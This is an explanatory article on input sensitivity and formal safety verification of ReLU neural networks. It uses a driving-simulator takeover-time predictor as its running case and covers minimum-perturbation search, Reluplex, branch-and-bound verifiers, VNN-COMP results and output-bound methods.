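# Input sensitivity in neural network safety verification, and the case of a driver takeover-time predictor

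## Input sensitivity, safety verification and the takeover-time predictor

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much a model's output can change when one of its inputs changes. Safety verification is the stricter task of proving mathematically that a system behaves acceptably for every input in a stated region, whereas ordinary testing only tries a sample of those inputs. Both are relevant to a neural network, a program that learns a calculation from examples, when its output is used in a decision that could injure someone and its inputs come from sensors, which always have some error.

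A conditionally automated car lets its driver read or use a phone, but when it meets a situation it can't handle, it must alert the driver to take back control. This alert is called a takeover request. Drivers' response times vary widely. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) quotes averages from earlier experiments that range from 0.87 seconds to brake to 19.8 seconds to respond to a countdown. It also cites a review of 129 studies in which drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a phone or other device, and when the request was a sound or a vibration.

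Takeover time is the time from a car's request that the driver take over until the driver has control. A car with a good estimate of it could sound the alarm earlier or tell a distracted driver to put the phone away. A neural network can make this estimate from data about the driver and the car. If it wrongly predicts "fast", the driver may get the alarm too late, whereas a wrong prediction of "slow" causes only some inconvenience. An engineer installing such a network therefore wants to know which inputs could change the prediction from "slow" to "fast", and how much those inputs would have to change.

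International rules already govern the handover. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems and calls the takeover request a "transition demand". The car must hand over safely, suspend unrelated activity on its displays when the demand comes, and be able to stop if the driver does not respond. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). In June 2026 a UNECE forum adopted a broader regulation for fully automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026)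 gives January 2027.

Researchers have answered the engineer's question with several different quantities. Some look for the smallest change in an input that alters the prediction. Others bound how far the output can move, or average an input's influence over many predictions. It can also make sense to test inputs in groups, because two changes that have no effect separately may alter the prediction together. All of these approaches start from the same few concepts.

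### Networks, features and perturbations

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. What goes in is a list of n features, x = (x1, …, xn), where a feature is one component of the input, such as the steering-wheel angle or the diameter of a pupil. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The neurons of the next layer do the same with the numbers they receive. In the networks that matter for this subject the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

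ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The last layer produces one score for each class, for example "slow" and "fast", and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights. After that, the network is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same scores.

ReLU makes this function piecewise linear. Each neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, and the scores are linear in the features as long as no neuron switches between these two states. The function bends where a neuron switches, so a slope measured at one input is exact up to the nearest bend but may be quite wrong beyond it. Piecewise linearity also makes proofs possible, because a verifier can use linear inequalities on each piece.

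A perturbation is a change p to one or more features of a given input, which turns x into x + p. To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Two are in common use. The infinity norm takes the largest change in any one feature and ignores the rest:

‖p‖∞ = max(|p1|, …, |pn|)

The Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line distance:

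‖p‖2 = √(p1² + … + pn²)

The infinity and Euclidean norms of a perturbation are equal when only one feature changes, but they can differ more as more features change. If each of 25 features changes by 0.1, the infinity norm is still 0.1, but the Euclidean norm is 0.5. A claim that a network tolerates "perturbations up to 0.1" therefore means little without a stated norm. Under the infinity norm it covers this change, but under the Euclidean norm it covers only a change one-fifth as large in each feature.

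The scale of the features matters just as much. An angle in degrees and a speed in miles per hour have no common unit, so engineers usually standardise each feature first by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. One standardised unit is then one standard deviation of that feature in the data. Perturbations of 0.3 standard deviations in pupil diameter and in steering angle therefore count as equally large, even if one is more likely on the road than the other.

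### Sensitivity, local robustness and the verifier

Sensitivity in its basic form concerns one feature at a time. Fix an input x, choose feature i, and hold all the other features still. The predicted class is insensitive to feature i up to a size ε if

class(x + t·ei) = class(x) for every t with |t| ≤ ε,

where ei is the list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Local robustness lets every feature move at once. A network is locally robust at x up to size ε if

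class(x + p) = class(x) for every p with ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε.

Local robustness up to ε implies insensitivity to each feature up to ε, since moving one feature is a special case of moving them all. The reverse does not hold. However, if insensitivity to a feature fails, the engineer knows which sensor to worry about, while a failure of local robustness may involve every feature at once.

Both definitions contain the words "for every", and no finite number of tests can prove such a statement about a continuous range of inputs. A verifier is a program that can. It takes a region of inputs and a property of the output, and either proves that the property holds throughout the region or returns a counterexample, a specific input in the region for which the property fails. Safe-SCAD, a project on the safety of shared control in autonomous driving, describes this procedure in guidance published by the University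 of York. The user submits a query about inputs and outputs, and the verifier returns a counterexample if the query fails.

To prove local robustness, the user has the verifier search the region for a counterexample, an input for which another class scores at least as high as the original one. If a complete search finds none, the property holds. With five classes this takes four searches, one for each rival class. Each search checks whether the margin, the original class's score minus the rival's, stays above zero everywhere in the region.

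A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Some sound verifiers may still return "unknown", for instance when they run out of time, and that result is not evidence for or against the property. A proof of local robustness also does not show that the predicted class is correct. If the network misclassifies a slow driver as "fast", a verifier may well prove that it would make the same error under every small perturbation.

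### A network with two features

A network with two features and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its output is the margin of "slow" over "fast":

m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7)

The predicted class is "slow" when the margin m is positive and "fast" otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0, because 0.5 − 0.7 is negative. The margin is therefore 0.5 and the class is "slow". Near this input, x2 has no effect on the margin, but once x2 passes 0.7, each step in x2 lowers the margin three times as much as an equal step in x1.

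Now suppose the features may change by up to 0.3. Raising a feature can only lower the margin or leave it unchanged, so we only need to check the largest increases.

| Input | m | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the starting point | 0.5 | slow |
| (0.8, 0.5), x1 raised by 0.3 | 0.2 | slow |
| (0.5, 0.8), x2 raised by 0.3 | 0.2 | slow |
| (0.8, 0.8), both raised by 0.3 | −0.1 | fast |

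The network passes the single-feature test for x1 and for x2 at this size, but (0.8, 0.8) is a counterexample to local robustness. The perturbation that produces this input has an infinity norm of 0.3 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.42. At size 0.2 the network is locally robust, because the margin is still 0.3 at the worst input in the region, (0.7, 0.7).

Random testing could easily miss the failure at 0.3. The inputs that yield "fast" fill a small triangle in one corner of the permitted square, about 0.46% of its area, so a tester who tried 100 random points would have about a 63% chance of missing it. With two features, checking the corners is an obvious step. But with 25 features, such a region has more than 33 million corners, and in a network with several layers the worst input may not be at a corner.

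### The takeover-time predictor

*Formal Analysis of a Neural Network Predictor in Shared-Control Autonomous Driving* (John Grese, Corina Păsăreanu and Erfan Pakdamanian, 2021) applies this kind of analysis to a network of realistic size, a takeover-time predictor. The predictor is a good test case for theories of sensitivity because verifiers can handle a network of its size, its features have plain physical meanings, and a wrong answer would have obvious consequences on the road.

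The data come from a driving-simulator experiment that Pakdamanian and colleagues describe in detail. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 but excluded three because of lost biometric signals and many missing values, leaving 17. Each participant sat at a gaming steering wheel in front of a 30-inch monitor, wearing eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance. The simulated car drove itself along a four-lane rural highway in sunny weather with no surrounding traffic. Meanwhile, the participant chatted with the experimenter, used a phone, read articles on a tablet or solved arithmetic questions.

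Each participant drove three trials with 15 takeover requests in each, or 45 in all. The 15 comprised six alarms for real hazards, six false alarms and three hazards with no alarm. The false and missing alarms were deliberate, to keep participants from trusting the system too much. The alarm was a single short tone that sounded about 140 metres, or 13 seconds, before the hazard. Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel at the same time, which marked the end of the takeover time.

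A prediction is useful only if the car has it before requesting a takeover, so the inputs come only from the ten seconds before each request. The researchers began with windows of 2 and 18 seconds, which earlier studies had suggested, and settled on ten after experiments. A sensor rate of up to 256 readings per second gives 2,560 observations per window and about 2 million across all participants, though these come from only 765 requests.

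The takeover-time predictor has 25 inputs, all in standardised units. They fall into three groups: eye tracking (including pupil diameter), the vehicle's controls and speed (including steering-wheel angle), and the car's surroundings. The paper by Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian names 24 of the inputs in its text and the 25th, RangeW, in its figures. Regulators are also interested in some of these signals. A proposed amendment to the new UN regulation, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), affects a paragraph about gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task.

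The inputs feed into three hidden layers of 21, 18 and 11 neurons, followed by five output scores. If every neuron connects to all those in the layer before, the network has 1,211 weights and constants, which is tiny by the standards of current AI but still far too many to check by hand. Each of the 50 hidden neurons can be on or off, which allows up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, each with its own linear formula. Many of these combinations can never occur, and a practical verifier has to rule out most of the rest without checking them one by one.

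The five classes run from the fastest takeovers to the slowest, with limits at 1612, 2802, 5180 and 6370 milliseconds. The limits are symmetric around 3991 milliseconds, and the outer two are twice as far from that midpoint as the inner two, which suggests that they were set at half a standard deviation and one standard deviation from the average takeover time. The lowest and highest limits are 4.8 seconds apart, and a car at 130 km/h covers about 172 metres in that time. Confusing neighbouring classes is less serious than confusing the fastest with the slowest, but both count as one error in the predictor's accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly, which is about 86%.

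### DeepTake and the verified network

DeepTake, which Pakdamanian and colleagues built from the same experiment, is easily confused with the takeover-time predictor. Its three networks predict whether the driver will take over at all, how long the takeover will take, and how well the driver will steer afterwards, which the researchers measured by how far the car strayed sideways. The reported accuracies are 96%, 93% and 83%, respectively.

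DeepTake uses a wider range of data than the takeover-time predictor. Besides eye movements and vehicle data, its inputs include heart-rate variability, skin conductance, the driver's gender, questionnaires on workload and stress, and the task occupying the driver. The researchers trained the networks on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and kept 15% for the final test. They also added synthetic examples of the rarer classes to balance the data. The best of the six other learning methods they tried reached 73% on takeover time.

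The 93% accuracy is for sorting takeover times into only three classes. With five classes, accuracy fell to 77%, and the researchers suggested that the features may not separate low from medium takeover times well enough.

| | Takeover-time predictor | DeepTake, three classes | DeepTake, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 21, 18 and 11 neurons | 23, 14 and 8 neurons | 23, 14 and 8 neurons |
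| Limits between classes (seconds) | 1.612, 2.802, 5.180, 6.370 | 2.6, 6.1 | 1.5, 2.6, 4.7, 6.1 |
| Accuracy | about 86% | 93% | 77% |

The takeover-time predictor and DeepTake are easy to confuse because Pakdamanian worked on both papers, and the University of York's project page, *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, lists both as products of the same project. Pakdamanian and colleagues also write that they analysed DeepTake's sensitivity and robustness with Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, and cite the paper by Grese, Păsăreanu and Pakdamanian as support. But the network in that paper has different layers, inputs and class limits from the published DeepTake models. A verifier's proof holds only for one particular set of weights, so even retraining on the same data would produce a network that needed its own proof. The results for the takeover-time predictor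 therefore give no guarantee about the DeepTake model with 93% accuracy.

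## The view that sensitivity is the smallest change that alters a prediction

An engineer who has to approve the takeover-time predictor for use in a car usually knows something about its sensors. The maker of an eye tracker, for instance, may state how far its reading of pupil diameter can be off. But the engineer doesn't know whether an error of that size could turn a prediction of "slow" into "fast". One view defines sensitivity entirely by this question, so that a network is sensitive to a feature if a small change in that feature alone alters the predicted class. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, measure sensitivity by the smallest such change, the minimum perturbation δ. The smaller δ is, the more sensitive the network is to that feature.

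The view suits safety work because δ has the same unit as the sensor's error. If the eye tracker is never off by more than 0.2 standardised units, and δ for pupil diameter is 0.3, an error in that sensor alone can't change the prediction for that input. δ also depends only on the decision, so a shift in the scores, large or small, matters only if it changes which class scores highest. Most importantly, a verifier can prove that no change smaller than δ alters the class.

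### The definition and a worked example

For an input x and a feature i,

δi(x) = min { |t| : class(x + t·ei) ≠ class(x) }

δ is the size of the smallest change t to feature i that alters the predicted class when the other features are held fixed. A tie between two classes counts as a change. If no value of t alters the class, δ is infinite. In practice, an engineer would consider only values that the sensor can produce, and might find that δ is larger than the largest change those values allow.

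The two-feature network introduced earlier has the margin m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7), and the starting input is (0.5, 0.5). With x2 at 0.5, the margin is 1 − x1, which reaches zero at x1 = 1, so δ for x1 is 0.5. With x1 at 0.5, the margin stays at 0.5 until x2 passes 0.7, then falls three times as fast as x2 rises. It reaches zero when 3(x2 − 0.7) = 0.5, or x2 ≈ 0.867, so δ for x2 is about 0.367. The network is therefore more sensitive to x2 than to x1 at this input.

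Ranking the features by slope would give the opposite order. At the starting input, the margin has a slope of −1 in x1 and 0 in x2, so x2 looks irrelevant. Unlike the slope, δ depends on how the margin changes all the way to the point where the class changes, including the bend at 0.7.

But the ranking by δ holds only for this input. At (0.9, 0.5), δ is 0.1 for x1 and about 0.233 for x2, so x1 is now the more sensitive feature. Both values are also lower because the margin is smaller there. An engineer therefore needs δ at many inputs before drawing a general conclusion about a feature, and a proof at one input does not guarantee the result at another.

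### Searching for δ

A verifier gives a yes-or-no answer about a region, but δ is a number. To find it, the engineer has to ask about a series of regions:

1. Fix every other feature at its value in x, and let feature i take any value from xi − ε to xi + ε.
2. For each rival class, ask the verifier whether any value in that interval gives the rival a score at least as high as the original class.
3. If the verifier proves that no rival can catch up, record ε as safe. If it returns a counterexample for any rival, record ε as failing.
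4. Set ε halfway between the largest safe value and the smallest failing value, and repeat until the two are close enough.

This method is called bisection, and it works like looking up a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle and discarding one half. For x2 in the small example, with an outer limit of 1, the steps are as follows.

| ε | Verifier's result | Range that must contain δ |
|---|---|---|
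| 1 | counterexample | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | counterexample | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | proved safe | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | counterexample | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | proved safe | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | proved safe | 0.34375 to 0.375 |

Each further check halves the remaining range. This works because every check covers a whole interval. If no change up to 0.3 alters the class, then no change up to 0.2 does, and a counterexample within 0.4 is also one within 0.5. Testing only the ends of the interval would not justify discarding half the range, because the class might switch to "fast" at 0.3 and back to "slow" at 0.45, and a test at 0.5 would miss both switches.

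The search ends with a lower and an upper bound on δ. The lower bound comes with a proof, and anyone can check the upper bound by running the network on a specific input that the search provides. A cautious engineer would use the lower bound. If the verifier returns "unknown" for some ε, the range stays wider than the engineer wanted, but both bounds are still correct.

For the takeover-time predictor, a search with an outer limit of one standardised unit and a final range narrower than 0.01 would take eight checks. With four rival classes, that is at most 32 queries per feature and 800 for all 25 features at a single input. The number is usually lower because a check can stop at its first counterexample. A counterexample may also lie well inside the interval, in which case the engineer can lower the failing value straight to that point.

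### Upward and downward changes

The search above is symmetric because it allows feature i to rise or fall by the same amount. Grese and Pasareanu also describe an asymmetric form with separate limits for a decrease and an increase, so the feature ranges from xi − δneg to xi + δpos. The symmetric δ is the smaller of the two. In the small example, δpos is 0.5 for x1 and about 0.367 for x2. No decrease in either feature alters the class, so δneg is infinite for both. Lowering x1 can only raise the margin, and lowering x2 leaves it unchanged.

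This difference matters when a sensor tends to be wrong in one direction. Suppose a worn sensor may read up to 0.4 units too low but never too high, and that the class changes after an increase of 0.1 or a decrease of 0.8. The true value may be up to 0.4 above the reading, which exceeds the 0.1 limit for an increase, so the sensor isn't good enough. If the sensor instead read up to 0.4 too high, the 0.8 limit for a decrease would apply, and the error would be well within it. The symmetric δ is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Grese and Pasareanu add that the asymmetric test can reveal biases in the network.

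An engineer can also query each rival class separately. A small perturbation might change a driver's predicted class from the slowest to the next slowest, while only a large one would change it to the fastest. The ordinary δ is the size of the small perturbation, even though the resulting mistake is fairly harmless. Grese and Pasareanu define targeted robustness for whole inputs as a proof that the network never predicts one particular class within a region. Targeting one class in the same way while perturbing a single feature would give the smallest sensor error that leads to the most dangerous mistake.

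### How a verifier decides a query

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, turn a query into a list of constraints and look for values that satisfy all of them. They give each neuron two variables, its value b before the ReLU and its value f after it. For the small network, with x2 free to move by 0.3, the list would be:

x1 = 0.5 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.8

b1 = x1 and b2 = x2 − 0.7

f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)

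1 − f1 − 3·f2 ≤ 0

The last line describes the failure, a margin of zero or less, so values that satisfy every line are a counterexample.

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and a case split makes those linear too. A neuron is either active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. In this query b1 is 0.5, so the first neuron is active. The second can be either, because b2 can be anything from −0.5 to 0.1. If it is inactive, the margin is 0.5. If it is active, f2 is at most 0.1 and the margin is at least 0.2. The margin is never zero, which completes the proof.

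Once each ReLU's case is fixed, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can decide whether the constraints have a common solution. But *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats each ReLU as an either-or choice may have to go through every combination of cases.

Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex", puts off case splits for as long as it can. It lets variables temporarily break their limits or the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input and two hidden neurons that returns inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged. They ask whether such an input can produce an output of at least 0.5. All the values start at zero, so the algorithm raises the output to 0.5 and then raises one neuron's f to match. That neuron now breaks the ReLU rule because its b is still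 zero. The algorithm raises b as well, which forces the network's input up to 0.5. After one more adjustment every constraint holds, so the algorithm has found such an input without splitting any cases.

In their full experiments, Katz and colleagues split a neuron only after the algorithm had repaired it five times. They also tightened the limits on each variable as the search went on, because a neuron whose b can't be negative needs no split. After they had split about 10% of the neurons, the tighter limits often settled all the others.

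Reluplex was compared with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. It solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query. Gurobi, the best of the other solvers, solved three. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison did not measure how quickly the solvers could prove that a query has none.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the successor to this program. Marabou began as an implementation of Reluplex written from scratch, with its own engine for linear constraints. Grese and Pasareanu name Marabou as the tool for automatic sensitivity and robustness checks.

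### Branch-and-bound with linear bounds

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), today's strongest verifiers begin by calculating a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. For each neuron that might be either active or inactive in the region being checked, the verifier replaces the ReLU with one straight line that is never below it and another that is never above it. It combines these lines through the layers into a single linear formula, whose lowest value over the region is easy to calculate. If that value is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise the bound may just be too loose, so the verifier uses a method called branch-and-bound, which splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases and calculates a tighter bound for each.

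A margin with a single feature z is enough to show the procedure:

m = 0.8 − ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(z − 0.5), for z from 0 to 1

The lowest margin is 0.3, at z = 0.5. To prove that the margin stays above zero, the verifier can replace ReLU(z) with z, since z is never negative here. It also needs a line that is never above ReLU(z − 0.5), and the simplest choice is zero. This gives m ≥ 0.8 − z, but that bound falls to −0.2 at z = 1, so it doesn't prove that the margin stays positive. The verifier then splits the ReLU(z − 0.5) neuron into two cases. The margin is 0.8 − z when z is at most 0.5 and z − 0.2 when z is larger, and it is at least 0.3 in both cases. Together they cover the interval, which proves that the margin is always positive.

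A better line would have made the split unnecessary. The line (z − 0.5)/2 is also never above ReLU(z − 0.5), and using it makes the terms in z cancel, leaving a bound of 0.3. The verifier α,β-CROWN automates both ideas. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lines step by step to raise the bound, and the β part includes the conditions created by each split in the calculation.

Earlier tools needed a slow linear-programming solver to account for the splits. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) accounted for them with bound calculations that run in parallel on graphics processors, and was up to a thousand times as fast as branch-and-bound with linear programming.

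### Why one free feature makes the problem easier

Katz and colleagues report that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for problems this hard, so no existing verifier is fast on every query.

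One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network calculates whether the formula is true, and the other half rules out values strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also be a fast way to solve Boolean satisfiability, a famously hard problem in logic.

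That construction needs a free input for every variable in the formula. When only one feature may change, the inputs lie along a straight line, and the verifier could follow it from one bend in the class scores to the next. The scores are linear between bends, so a linear equation gives the point where another class's score equals that of the predicted class.

The number of bends is limited, too. In the takeover-time predictor, each of the 21 neurons in the first hidden layer can switch at most once along the line, so together they divide it into at most 22 pieces. Within each piece, each of the 18 neurons in the next layer can switch at most once, which makes at most 22 × 19 = 418 pieces. The 11 neurons in the last hidden layer raise the limit to 418 × 12 = 5,016. A computer can easily check that many pieces, and the number is far below the 2⁵⁰ combinations possible in principle. For a network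 this small, an engineer could calculate the δ of one feature exactly without a general-purpose verifier. The limit grows quickly with the number of layers, so this method is less certain to work for deep networks.

When all 25 features can vary, the inputs no longer lie on a single line. The points where the network's output bends become surfaces that cross one another in 25 dimensions, many more neurons can switch on or off, and the bounds get looser. Single-feature queries avoid these problems, but they don't cover two sensors being wrong at the same time.

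### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, gives the best picture of current tools because the organisers run them all on cloud computers of equal cost. It grew from eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries in 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). α,β-CROWN came first that year, solving 3,164 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108.

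| Benchmark | Network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, 400 to 800 inputs | 62 of 62 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition, deliberately hard queries | convolutional networks trained to be provably robust | 38 of 60 |

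ACAS Xu is the most similar to the takeover-time predictor. Its 45 small networks take in measurements such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and output one of five instructions for the drone. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours in total to prove one property on 41 of these networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query, and three tools solved the whole set. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup, but the methods have clearly also improved.

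The benchmark on aircraft parts comes from Collins Aerospace and includes queries much like the engineer's. Some of these queries change between 2 and 16 of a network's inputs by 5% to 40% and keep the rest fixed. Seven tools solved every query in the benchmark.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has far more parameters than any network in the hard image set, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its queries, some of which change only one pixel. The hard set was chosen to include queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. With 50 hidden neurons, the takeover-time predictor is well within the range of current tools, at least for changes to one feature. The run times covered later support this.

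A verifier is a program and may have bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, had none. Running two unrelated verifiers would be sensible before relying on a δ in a safety argument.

A subtler problem is rounding error, which arises because computers store numbers with limited precision. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against it do not guarantee soundness. The competition's rules now treat a counterexample as borderline if it meets the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Rounding matters in the search for δ because bisection closes in on the point where the margin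 is zero. An engineer should therefore stop the search while the gap between the safe and failing values is still much larger than any rounding error.

### An early study of a leukaemia classifier

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to measure sensitivity with formal methods. The researchers used nuXmv, a model checker, which represents a system as a set of possible states and searches for one that violates a property. Their network had 20 hidden neurons and distinguished two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes, which they had selected from 7,129. They trained it on 38 samples, and it correctly classified 32 of the 34 test samples (94%).

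The researchers added noise to the inputs as a percentage of each value, starting with a wide range and reducing it until nuXmv verified that no noise within it caused an error. At ±11%, this held for every test sample that the network had classified correctly. Some samples withstood noise of 50%, while others, close to the boundary between the classes, withstood much less.

The ±11% result covers only whole-percentage changes, so the proof does not cover a 4.5% change in one gene. If the noise applies to five genes, each sample has 23⁵ combinations, or about 6.4 million. On a network this small, ordinary testing could give the same guarantee by trying them all. The researchers also applied the noise to all the inputs together, so the result measures local robustness rather than a δ for any one gene.

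Naseer and colleagues define the sensitivity of a single input much as Grese and Pasareanu do, by changing that input and leaving the others alone. But they assessed it from the counterexamples that nuXmv returned for noise in all the inputs. None of these counterexamples had positive noise at input i5, and positive noise was more common than negative at i2. The researchers suggested that such results could show which measurements need the greatest precision.

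The researchers also state that they did not search exhaustively for counterexamples, which weakens the finding about i5. A model checker returns whichever counterexamples it reaches first, so it may not have returned those with positive noise at i5. The researchers could have settled this by requiring positive noise at i5 and using nuXmv to check whether any counterexample remained.

Noise was also more likely to cause errors in samples of the less common of the two leukaemia types, which made up about 30% of the training data. The researchers took this as confirmation that the imbalance in the training data had biased the network. That is plausible, but samples of the less common type may simply be harder to classify. The researchers tested only one network, and would have had to train another on balanced data to rule this out.

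## The view that sensitivity is a bound on how far the output can move

The minimum perturbation δ only makes sense when the output is a class that can change. If the takeover-time predictor gave a time in seconds instead, the engineer would need to know how many seconds the prediction could move if the pupil reading were off by 0.2 standardised units. In another view of sensitivity, which starts from this question, a network is sensitive if a small change in the input can move the output a long way, and the aim is to prove an upper limit on how far the output can move.

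Such a limit is just as useful for a classifier, because the margin between two classes is also a number. If the margin is 0.5 and no permitted perturbation can move it by more than 0.4, the class can't change.

A bound on the slope can also cover a whole region, because it holds between any two inputs in that region, whereas δ holds for only one input. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, count this as an advantage over certificates for particular inputs.

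Bounds for connected components can also be multiplied. Suppose the predicted takeover time moves by at most 0.5 seconds per standardised unit of pupil diameter, and the alarm system shifts its warning by at most 1.5 seconds for each second of predicted time. Then an eye-tracker error of one unit shifts the warning by at most 0.75 seconds. This calculation uses the network's bound but no details of its inner workings.

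The main weakness of this view is that a proven limit may be far larger than any movement that can occur. Such a limit is still true, but an engineer can't prove much with it. Most research on this view therefore tries to tighten the limits with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Maximum sensitivity

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, define the maximum sensitivity of a network F at an input x as the largest deviation of the output when no feature moves by more than r:

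ε(x, r) = max { ‖F(x + p) − F(x)‖∞ : ‖p‖∞ ≤ r }

Earlier definitions averaged the deviation over many inputs. Xiang and colleagues accept that an average can help in designing a network, but a safety proof needs the worst case.

They calculate it one layer at a time:

1. For each neuron, find the highest and lowest sums it can receive when every input to its layer moves by at most r. The sum is linear, so it can rise or fall by r times the total of the neuron's absolute weights.
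2. Apply the activation function to both extremes. The neuron's largest deviation is the larger of the two differences from its normal output.
3. Take the largest deviation of any neuron in the layer and use it as r for the next layer.

Step 2 works if the activation function is monotonic, meaning its output never falls when its input rises. The S-shaped logistic and tanh functions have this property, as does ReLU, so the method also covers networks that Reluplex can't handle.

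The method's simplicity makes its bound looser, as the small network introduced earlier shows. Its margin is m = 1 − ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2 − 0.7), the input is (0.5, 0.5), and we let each feature move by up to 0.25. The first neuron's output then ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, which is at most 0.25 from its normal value. The second neuron receives a sum between −0.45 and 0.05, so its output can rise from its normal value of 0 to at most 0.05. Step 3 keeps the larger deviation, 0.25, and applies it to both neurons. The margin subtracts the first neuron's output once and the second's three times, so the calculated deviation is 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.0.

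The true maximum is 0.40, which occurs when both features rise by 0.25 and the margin falls by 0.25 + 3 × 0.05. All the slack enters at step 3, where the limit for the second neuron is five times the most it can change, and the output layer multiplies the excess by three. Keeping a separate limit for each neuron would give exactly 0.40 here. In deeper networks, even separate limits leave some slack, because they allow every neuron to take its worst value at the same time, and there may be no input for which that happens.

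Xiang and colleagues present the final number as the maximum sensitivity, but for a network with several layers it is generally only an upper bound. The method is still sound, because an overestimate cannot cause it to miss an unsafe output.

### Covering the input region with boxes

With a margin of 0.5 and a calculated deviation of 1.0, the engineer can't rule out a change of class, although none is possible. Xiang and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing the region into small boxes. They run the network at the centre of each box and calculate the maximum sensitivity for the box's radius, which gives a range that must contain every output from that box. Their algorithm then returns one of three answers:

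- UNSAFE, if the centre of some box lies in the region and its output violates the safety requirement. That centre is a counterexample.
- SAFE, if none of the ranges overlaps the unsafe outputs.
- UNCERTAIN, if some range overlaps the unsafe outputs but no centre violates the requirement.

SAFE and UNSAFE results are both sound. After an UNCERTAIN result, the user can try again with smaller boxes. In the small example, with "slow" as the required class, two more attempts are enough.

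| Box radius | Boxes | Largest calculated deviation | Lowest possible margin, as calculated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | UNCERTAIN |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.125 | UNCERTAIN |
| 0.0625 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | SAFE |

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a robotic arm with two joints. A network with five hidden neurons predicted the position of the arm's end from the two joint angles. The training data covered only angles between 75° and 105°, but the predicted position had to stay inside a given rectangle for all angles between 60° and 120°. With a box radius of 0.05 radians, or about 3°, the method returned UNCERTAIN. The researchers then ran 5,000 random simulations and found no unsafe output, but this didn't prove that none existed. With a radius of 0.02 radians, the method returned SAFE. This result doesn't show that the predicted positions are accurate,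 and their accuracy is most doubtful for angles outside the training range.

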